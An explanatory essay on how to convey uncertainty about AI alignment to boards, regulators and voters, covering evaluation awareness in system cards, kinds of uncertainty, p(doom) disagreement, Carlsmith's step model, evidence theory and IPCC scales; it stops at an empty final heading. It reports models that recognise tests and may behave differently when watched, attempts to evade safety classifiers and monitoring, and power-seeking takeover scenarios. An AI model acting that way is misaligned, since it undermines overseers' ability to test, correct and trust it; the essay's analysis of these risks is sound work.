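# How to tell boards, regulators and the public what is not known about AI alignment

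## What is uncertain about AI alignment, and who has to decide

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend for it. A company that asks an AI agent to repair a fault in its accounting software also wants the agent to leave the customer records alone, keep the logs running and stop when told to. An aligned agent repairs the fault and respects these limits, including any that nobody thought to write down.

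Uncertainty about alignment starts with how developers make large language models. They train a model on vast amounts of text, then reward some kinds of answer and discourage others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The result is a network of billions of numbers, and no one can simply read the model's aims (if "aims" is the right word) from them. Developers therefore put the model in thousands of situations, record what it does and publish the results in a document called a system card. Most of what anyone can say about a particular model's alignment rests on these tests, and specialists disagree about how far to rely on them.

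Most of the directors, regulators, legislators and voters who have to decide about AI are not specialists and cannot check the technical or philosophical claims themselves. The information that would help them depends on what kind of thing is unknown, and the word "uncertainty" covers several quite different kinds.

### Whether the tests measure what matters

A test result on today's model is useful to a board mainly for predicting what the model will do in customers' hands, and whether the methods that kept it in line will also work on its successor. Successive models share much of their design and training, which is some reason to expect results to carry over. But a good record can reflect inability. A model too weak to break out of its test environment will pass a test of whether it breaks out, and passing is little evidence of what a stronger model would do. Nobody has settled how far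 results carry over from one generation to the next.

Another problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring it, explains why it can distort test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it works out that the scene is simulated and its actions there will have no consequences.

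*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in its study distinguishes internally, at some layers of the network, between evaluation and ordinary use. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The model had remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. This awareness appears to grow with model size. If that trend holds, tests will be least informative for the largest models, which are the ones people most want to test.

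Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged the problem in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, writing that rates of evaluation awareness are "significant, and not always verbalized". Awareness that is not verbalized is harder to detect, because the easiest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In the same passage, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5 ahead of other developers' models for aligned behaviour. That ranking may be correct, but it comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

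Anthropic also tried to remove Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by suppressing the internal activity that goes with recognising a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, quotes the result as modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful standing instructions and with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would have the same suspicion in real use and refuse just as often. thezvi remarks that it should not be so difficult to find out which is right, and notes that the suppression mostly reduced the awareness the model puts into words and had much less effect on unspoken awareness, so the experiment only partly removed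 what it was meant to remove.

### Doubt about a claim and doubt about its evidence

The uncertainties in the last few paragraphs are all *ignorance*, which the technical literature calls epistemic uncertainty. They come from a lack of knowledge, and evidence could reduce them. For example, the question of whether Mythos 5 would act differently if it believed every test was real work has an answer, and researchers might find it with better instruments.

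*Randomness*, or aleatory uncertainty, is doubt that comes from chance and remains even when someone understands the process completely. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model given the same request will sometimes do different things. Even a developer who knew for certain that once in ten thousand runs an agent deletes a file it should not touch could not predict which run it would be. More research would not remove that uncertainty, but backups would allow the file to be restored.

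van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review that draws on many disciplines, observe that judgements about future risk generally mix the two, and that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to how people communicate pure ignorance. They also draw a distinction that bears directly on test results. *Direct* uncertainty is about the claim itself, whether the claim is a fact, a number or a scientific hypothesis. *Indirect* uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence and the science underneath it.

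Their example is a coin that has been flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, and that number is enough to describe the doubt about the coin. But if the person who supplied the coin might be a trickster, the coin might have two heads. How far to trust the "one half" then depends on what one knows about the supplier, which is hard to turn into a number.

An invented test report shows the same structure. A developer runs an agent 1,000 times, and the agent tries to disable its own monitoring twice. The exact binomial 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.02% to about 0.7%. This is direct uncertainty, and ten thousand runs would reduce it. But if the agent recognised the test, the runs measure how often it misbehaves when it detects that it is being observed. More runs would narrow the interval for that rate without showing how often the agent misbehaves when it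 detects no observation. A report that gives the interval but omits this doubt about the test will look more precise as the developer spends more on testing.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this indirect kind of complaint about a real system card. The essay calls the card particularly thorough and honest about its limits, but gives three reasons to trust some of its verdicts less. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. The card underestimates evaluation awareness. The AI models that graded the results come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. These reasons show that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant but, as the essay points out, they don't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

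### The open philosophical questions

Suppose researchers solved all of that and could make a model pursue whatever they specified. Someone would still have to do the specifying.

Aligning a model with "what people intend" requires deciding whose values count. They could be those of the user, the company that deploys the model, the developer, or anyone else the answer affects. A hiring assistant can do what an employer wants and still treat applicants badly. Some philosophers would also include future generations and animals, which would change what a model should do about farming or energy, for example.

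It is unclear what a model should do when moral traditions conflict. For example, a patient who could recover might ask an AI medical assistant for help refusing treatment on religious grounds. Moral traditions differ on whether the patient's choice or the patient's life comes first. A developer might have the assistant follow the local majority, the law, or a compromise that weights each view by how credible it seems, or might have it stay out of the matter. Each of these policies, including staying out, is itself a moral position that somebody will reject.

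Moral realists think moral questions have correct answers, and anti-realists deny it. The dispute affects what alignment could aim at. If the realists are right, a very capable system might find correct answers that people have missed, and there would be a case for letting it correct us. But those answers might require something most humans would hate. If the anti-realists are right, alignment can only aim at the values people actually have.

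Another open question is whether AI systems have interests of their own. If a model can fare well or badly, training, deleting or confining it matters morally for the model's own sake, and the limits people intend to place on it might wrong it. Anthropic included a model welfare report alongside the safety tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. This shows that at least one developer treats the question as open, but it is not evidence about the answer.

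*Moral uncertainty* means not knowing which values or principles are right, rather than not knowing the facts. In the case of the patient, one could know everything about the illness, the prognosis and the model, and still not know whether the assistant should argue for treatment. Testing cannot reduce that doubt, so when a technical report does not mention it, readers can easily mistake a moral choice for a finding.

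### How hard specialists think alignment is

*Expert disagreement*, or consensus uncertainty, is doubt that an audience encounters as conflict among experts. For example, experts disagree so widely about how difficult alignment is that people on the same panel can be talking about different problems.

Some optimists expect advanced intelligence to bring good behaviour with it. The psychologist Steven Pinker appears to hold a similar view, since he treats the alignment worry as largely unfounded even if machines reach general human-level ability. Jonathan Barlow has argued for a similar conclusion from virtue epistemology, the branch of philosophy that ties knowledge to good intellectual character. The usual objection is that a system could be very good at achieving its goals without having any goals that people value.

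More modest optimists accept that misaligned systems are possible but expect the market to keep them from release, because companies want products that work and do not embarrass them. The policy analyst Dean Ball appears to take this view, and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun probably holds a similar one. The argument is strongest for harms that customers can see quickly and trace to a product. It is weaker for harms that arrive late, are thinly spread or come all at once. A related view is that the market will probably be enough when combined with conscientious employees, existing law and ordinary social pressure. Much then depends on whether problems appear gradually enough for norms and rules to adapt.

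Most researchers in AI safety work on a less cheerful assumption, that alignment will not come by default but is within reach of a serious effort: targeted research, new regulation, more caution inside the laboratories than competition would produce by itself. Much of the grantmaking of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, seems to rest on it. At the far end, many researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, along with campaigners such as PauseAI, think the problem is out of reach with present methods and that only a halt or a drastic slowdown would be safe. (Some people at every point on this range also put a number on their fear of catastrophe.)

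A legislator who compromises between these views may end up with a law that neither side's reasoning supports. Costly rules are wasteful and may do harm if the market suffices, while moderate rules achieve very little if the pessimists are right.

### Who decides what

A laboratory's board can decide whether the company releases a model, holds it back or pauses training. Its directors see the internal test results and what a delay would cost.

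The board of a company that buys AI makes a narrower decision about whether to let a model act on the company's systems, with what permissions and under whose supervision. It controls the model's access but usually has to take the developer's word about training and testing. Such boards may soon have to account for these choices in public. In 2025, an advisory committee of investors recommended that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

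A regulator decides whether the evidence in a particular case justifies an order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would need evidence that the risk was both imminent and catastrophic, and much of it would come from tests with the weaknesses described above.

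Legislators decide what the regulator may do and when, which often means writing a disputed technical property into law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Tests would have to establish whether a given model has that ability, and a model may recognise a shutdown test as readily as any other. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may advance it without its Republican co-author. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

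Voters elect legislators and sometimes decide policy directly. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Because the poll question combined AI with data centers, we can't tell how many of those voters were thinking of alignment rather than their electricity bills.

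### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. (An executive order of the same day replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government usage.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clauses. Each company will run internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment, particularly for cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive their reports and "ensure any issues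 identified are remediated".

That last clause makes people who have mostly never had to assess alignment responsible for it. Directors know how to read an audit, and the accord follows the familiar form of a financial one. But the auditor reports whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a control can do so and still mislead, for instance when it counts misbehaviour in tests that the model recognises. The committee could then receive a clean audit without learning how the model behaves outside those tests, which is what it most needs to know. To notice the gap, its members would have to ask about the quality of the evidence as well as the result.

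Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what the accord leaves open: who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test, whether anyone publishes the reports, and what a committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly and work out common standards, but Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. California has passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may fill some of the accord's gaps.

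The government followed up on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with 120 days to report. At its first meeting, the task force set up a working group on implementing the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton has since taken a firmer line than the accord's wording. After reports that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, he said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports and told developers whose products hack websites "you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

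On 3 December the task force met the signatories and set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing the White House statement, lists an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date too. Reuters reported no agreement on test methods or on publishing the audits. The committees are meant to review each company's compliance with the accord at that meeting, but a company can comply in full without anyone having established that its models are aligned.

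## The case for giving probabilities

A director on one of these committees will eventually ask how likely the company's model is to do something disastrous. Many forecasters and decision theorists think the answer should be a number, however rough, because people can think they agree that a disaster is "unlikely" while having very different probabilities in mind.

People who favour giving probabilities have a classic example from American intelligence. In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack, which surprised his questioner, who had understood something much lower. Kent recalls in *Words of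 Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked his colleagues, and found that each had had different odds in mind when agreeing to the wording, ranging from 20:80 to 80:20.

So a member who thought an attack unlikely and a member who expected one had both approved the same sentence. If they had written down numbers, someone would have asked what one knew that the other didn't. The problem wasn't limited to that board. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* includes a tabulation in which the most common reading of "serious possibility" is 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff. Only about half of each group agreed to within ten points.

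Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned separate odds to eleven phrases, but found that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Their second chart started from the numbers and had five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points; "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12; "chances about even" 50%, give or take 10; "probably not" 30%, give or take 10; and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5. They kept the word "possible", without adjectives, for important matters to which nobody could assign odds.

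Kent called the colleagues who resisted this "poets". Their best objection was that many readers are poets too and will miss the precision the writer intends. Kent admitted this, and his chart never became a standard part of the estimates, though the UN's climate panel now publishes a fixed scale of the same kind. But the objection applies more to defined words than to numbers. A reader who has never seen the chart may take "improbable" as a dismissal when the writer means a 30% chance, as Kent himself worried, but will understand "30%" without a glossary.

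Kent also suspected that vague phrases protect the people who write them. Nobody could have shown that "serious possibility" was wrong, whatever happened in Yugoslavia. An analyst who gives numbers builds a record, and after a few hundred forecasts anyone can check whether the events she called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

### Anthropic's "very low"

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "very low", and the card's summary gives no number. The risk concerns a system that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets and conceal what it does, and whose actions could "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". A reasonable person could describe either one chance in a hundred or one in a million as very low, but for a danger this grave the two call for quite different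 decisions.

The same summary reports that Opus 5 tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. Nobody can count catastrophes that way, which is presumably why Anthropic describes their risk with a word instead of a number.

Anthropic has continued to rate the risk "very low" even though, by its own account, the risk has risen. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the rating for that model as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", and thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* gives the later model's rating in almost the same terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A director can tell from these ratings that the risk has risen, but not whether it rose by a tenth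 or tenfold.

Words such as "low" and "very low" give readers little idea of the size of a risk. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's summary first rated the alignment risk "low". Sixteen days after the card's date, the company changed this to "very low" to match the detailed section. It looks like an editing slip, but anyone who had relied on the summary could not tell how much the change mattered. In September 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5 "low", and readers cannot tell from the word alone how much risk that means.

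Kent's chart would not have helped here, because its bottom band runs from about 2% to 12%, which is far too coarse for global catastrophes. A developer would need several bands below 1%, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's evidence could support a choice between them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* doubts the tests and also points out that Anthropic ran no new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. The Opus 5 rating rests on a similar comparison, with Fable 5. A comparison can show that one model is about as risky as another, but somebody still has to judge how risky the first one was. If Anthropic had to write "below one in ten thousand", it would at least have to explain how it knows.

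### What to do with conflicting numbers

Numbers can confuse a decision-maker too, particularly when advisers offer several at once. In spring 2011, American officials argued over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the accounts of what President Obama heard. The leader of the CIA team on the case put the chance as high as 95%. Michael Morell, the deputy director of intelligence, said 60%. Most people in the room seemed to put it at around 80%, and a few put it at 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and, according to the paper, concluded that the odds were about even.

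Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have done better. They start with what a personal probability means. Suppose you can choose between two bets for the same prize. You win the first if a foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if you draw a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If you prefer the first bet, you think the leader's chance of falling is at least 30%. An experimenter could find your probability by changing the mix of marbles until you no longer care which bet you get, even if you had never thought of yourself as having one.

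Suppose you draw a marble from one of two urns that you can't tell apart. One has 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other has 80. Your chance of drawing red is 60%, the average. If you had reason to think you were twice as likely to be drawing from the urn with 80, your chance would be about 67%. On this reasoning, a range always implies a single number, and an adviser who gives only the range leaves the listener to work it out. The plain average of 40, 60, 80 and 95% is about 69%, well above even odds.

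Obama also had reason to trust some of the figures less. The lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue the sceptical side. In KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), Friedman adds that Morell told the President he was shading his own 60% downward because he remembered the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to this kind of caution because it confuses how likely something is with how bad it would be to get it wrong. People estimating AI risks face the same temptation. A safety researcher who raises 2% to 10% to get the board's attention, or a product manager who lowers it to 0.1% to avoid a delay, is making part of the board's decision for it.

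Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes this reading of the President. On his view Obama did not settle on a probability of one half, and had to make the decision without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama did complain of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", which fits Kay's account at least as well. (Bin Laden was in the compound. That doesn't settle which estimate was the best one, since a 40% chance comes off quite often.)

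There are also limits to how far the averaging applies to AI. It assumes that the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of two analysts who both start by thinking a war 5% likely. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should probably go above 40%, rather than settle on the average of 35%. Friedman and Zeckhauser also set aside the case where nobody can list the possible answers. Unlike the question of whether a man is in a house, the question of how a highly capable AI system might cause a catastrophe may have many answers that nobody has thought of.

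### How far apart the AI estimates are

The estimates on bin Laden differed by a factor of about three, but those on AI differ by far more. People in the field use *p(doom)* to mean a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99%, while Yann LeCun's is below 1%.

These are two outspoken individuals, but more careful exercises have also found a wide spread. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a group of sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and a group of concerned participants gave 25%. In a separate tournament, the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38%.

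The numbers at least led people to ask where the disagreement came from, as Kent had wanted. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics thought sweeping changes usually come slowly, and doubted that people can learn much from long chains of theoretical argument. A legislator who knows these reasons still has to decide whom to believe, but can ask better questions than one who has heard only that experts are divided.

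Surveys that don't ask for probabilities can conceal large disagreements. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which sounds close to a consensus. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and hears colleagues say 30%, could sincerely agree with both. A minister who reads only the first result will probably not realise that the 77% could include researchers who think the chance is that low.

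Field finds that respondents' beliefs fall into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see it as an agent that may develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well. This is the idea that very different goals can lead a system to seek the same things, including its own survival. People who knew the concept were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

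That may be partly true, but the survey supports it only weakly. The correlation is only -0.23, and about 90% of those invited did not reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and they would know the vocabulary and share the worry in any case. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about alignment. Field gave respondents a short text that included arguments for taking the risk seriously, but their views shifted too little for him to claim a significant effect.

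### Multiplying the steps

One way to make a p(doom) more transparent is to break it into steps. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities together.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
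|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 0.65 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 0.65 | 14% |
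| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to above 10%. His original estimate is now mainly of historical interest, but readers can still put their own numbers into its six steps. Someone who treats the first two steps as certain, for example, gets about 10% from his numbers for the other four.

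Critics, among them Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that the method makes the final probability too low. People are reluctant to give any step a probability as high as 97%, and modest underestimates at each of six steps multiply into a large one. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the result from 5% to 12%. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true, as the method requires. In a world where companies are already deploying misaligned systems because they look attractive, for instance, damaging behaviour may be much more likely than it seems today. A single chain of steps also leaves out every other route to disaster.

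I think the bias is better described as favouring whichever outcome the author did not break into steps. Suppose safety requires six safeguards to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all six hold is then only 53%, so the same multiplication makes the world look dangerous. A regulator who receives a calculation based on what has to go wrong could also ask for one based on what has to go right.

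### Whether a government should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on these estimates at all. Their 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, argues that the estimates rest on personal judgement, because extinction by AI has no record of similar cases and no accepted theory to calculate from. Insurers, by contrast, have records of many similar events, and astronomers estimating the risk from asteroids have observations and well-tested physics.

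We can trust a person's judgement if it has a good record, but a record is little help in judging forecasts of rare events. A forecaster who says 1% and another who says 0.01% will look equally good for as long as the event doesn't happen, and a good record on elections doesn't show which of them is right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a hunch is not such a reason, even when it is stated as a precise number. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

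Kent knew the danger of numbers that look firmer than they are. His office once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. In case the tables became separated from their warnings, the staff printed a red instruction across them never to use them without the cautionary text, a safeguard that a p(doom) in a headline lacks.

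Forecasters can rightly answer part of this objection by pointing out that leaving a probability out of a document doesn't take it out of the decision. Imagine a law that costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. On expected cost alone, the law is worth passing if the chance is above 0.2%. A legislator who votes against it because the risk is "speculative" has in effect put the chance below that, or doubts that the law would work. So the law's opponents are also relying on a personal judgement, but an unstated one. The legislator doesn't need a precise estimate, only some idea of whether the chance is above or below 0.2%.

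That answer works better for some decisions than for others. When estimates run from 0.1% to 25%, the threshold in this example falls inside the range, so the decision depends on which estimate is right, and nobody can check that. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single official figure would claim too much in such a case. But publishing the range and the arguments behind it is a better response than going back to the phrase "serious possibility".

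### Belief and Plausibility

Some members of the forecasting team behind the 0.1% and 25% figures have since moved towards a compromise. They have written that alternatives to probability deserve more weight, according to Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn describes one alternative, from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three faces hidden. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? The visible faces alone suggest 1/3. But only one of the six faces definitely has a star, so the evidence *for* a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two faces definitely have none, but the other four could have one, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance. Seeing all six faces would remove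 it, and Belief, Plausibility and probability would then be the same number.

Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that the catastrophe (or star) happens, certainty that it does not, and ignorance, which add up to one. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, which covers everything the contrary evidence does not rule out. Lohn calculates probability as p = C/(C+N), which gives 1/3 for the die.

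The triplet can distinguish between claims that share the same p(doom). An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a well-understood risk that will probably not come about, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which has the same ratio of C to N but means that there is hardly any evidence either way. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group could even hold the same Belief in catastrophe, though nobody asked them. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against it.

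Combining experts is harder. Lohn takes two who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe, and the result depends heavily on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are ignorance, neither expert has offered any evidence against catastrophe, and two independent pieces of evidence for it reinforce each other. Their joint ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32, higher than either expert's own. (The two analysts with separate evidence of a coming war follow the same logic.)

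If the remainders (0.85 and 0.80) are instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule treats conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 0.71, which raises the figure for catastrophe from 0.03 to 0.042. In a third version, an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and reassigns the other 70% of each judgement to ignorance.

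| What the experts' remainders mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
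| The same, but both experts read the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The last row uses a kind of averaging because two readings of the same articles are not two independent pieces of evidence. AI experts probably also rely on the same evidence most of the time.

So two experts with fixed levels of confidence can produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on choices that a board would never see. Lohn acknowledges that the rules give varied and sometimes paradoxical results. In a well-known example from the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about and so gives complete certainty that the patient has a tumour.

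Lohn's formula for probability has a similar fault. For an expert with some evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, [0.2, 0, 0.8], the formula gives 0.2/(0.2 + 0), which is 1. An expert who admits to not knowing four-fifths of what matters would be recorded as certain of catastrophe. Similarly, someone who had seen only one face of the die, with a star on it, would have to conclude that every roll will come up stars. This happens because the formula leaves ignorance out and extrapolates from whatever evidence there is, however little. Lohn's footnote describes ignorance as effectively an even prior, but dividing the 0.8 equally between the two outcomes would give a probability of catastrophe of 0.6, not 1. The example is not an unusual case, since [0.2, 0, 0.8] is one of the two triplets in the first row of the table.

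The fault lies in converting the triplet to a probability and doesn't undermine the triplet itself. A Belief of 0.2 with a Plausibility of 1 sensibly describes that expert's position. Lohn's recommendation is also modest. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would doubt that the gap between the answers should affect a choice that has to be made today. But they too want advisers to state both the probability and how far more information might move it. This matters when a board can wait. If a month of testing could change a 5% estimate of a risk to 1% or 20%, a delay may be well worthwhile. If no available test would change the estimate, the board might as well decide now.

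Anthropic's answers to Lohn's two questions would show which of two very different things "very low" means. It could mean something like [0.001, 0.9, 0.099], which is strong evidence of safety and a Plausibility of 0.1, or [0.001, 0.1, 0.899], which is little evidence of anything and a Plausibility of 0.9. The evidence for catastrophe is equally slight in both, but the second would give a board good reason to pay for better tests before the next release.

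## The case for a joint expert assessment

A legislator who hears one expert put the risk at 0.1% and another at 25% can ask both how strong their evidence is, but she can't check their answers. She may not even know whether their views are typical or at opposite extremes of the field. People who favour a joint assessment think specialists should work this out among themselves before they advise her. One body would read the research, report what nearly all its members accept, and explain where they differ and why. An official could still quote a convenient outlier, but opponents could cite the assessment in reply.

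The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Every six or seven years, hundreds of scientists assess the published research, including some on the ethics of climate policy, and governments then approve the summary line by line.

### The climate panel's two scales

IPCC authors have two separate ways of describing doubt. The first is a likelihood scale, which gives each term a fixed range of probability.

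| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can add a few finer terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95% and above. The scale lets readers follow a judgement from one report to the next. The panel judged it "likely" in 2001 that human activity had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. By the panel's own estimate, the chance that this judgement was wrong fell from at most a third to at most a tenth, and then to at most a twentieth.

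The second is a confidence rating. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two grades into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. In the example of the covered coin, likelihood would describe the coin, and confidence how much to trust the person who supplied the coin. The panel normally attaches a likelihood only to findings in which it has high or very high confidence.

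If an AI panel followed the same rules, it could probably express high confidence that models often recognise tests. It would have to report low confidence in almost any estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, and would normally give no likelihood. That would frustrate a director who wanted a number, but she would learn that the experts lack the evidence to agree on one.

The likelihood terms would need changing. A 25% chance of human extinction counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC scale, which is far too mild a word. Like Kent's chart, the scale is also too coarse at the bottom, with a single term for everything below 1%.

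### How readers understand the terms

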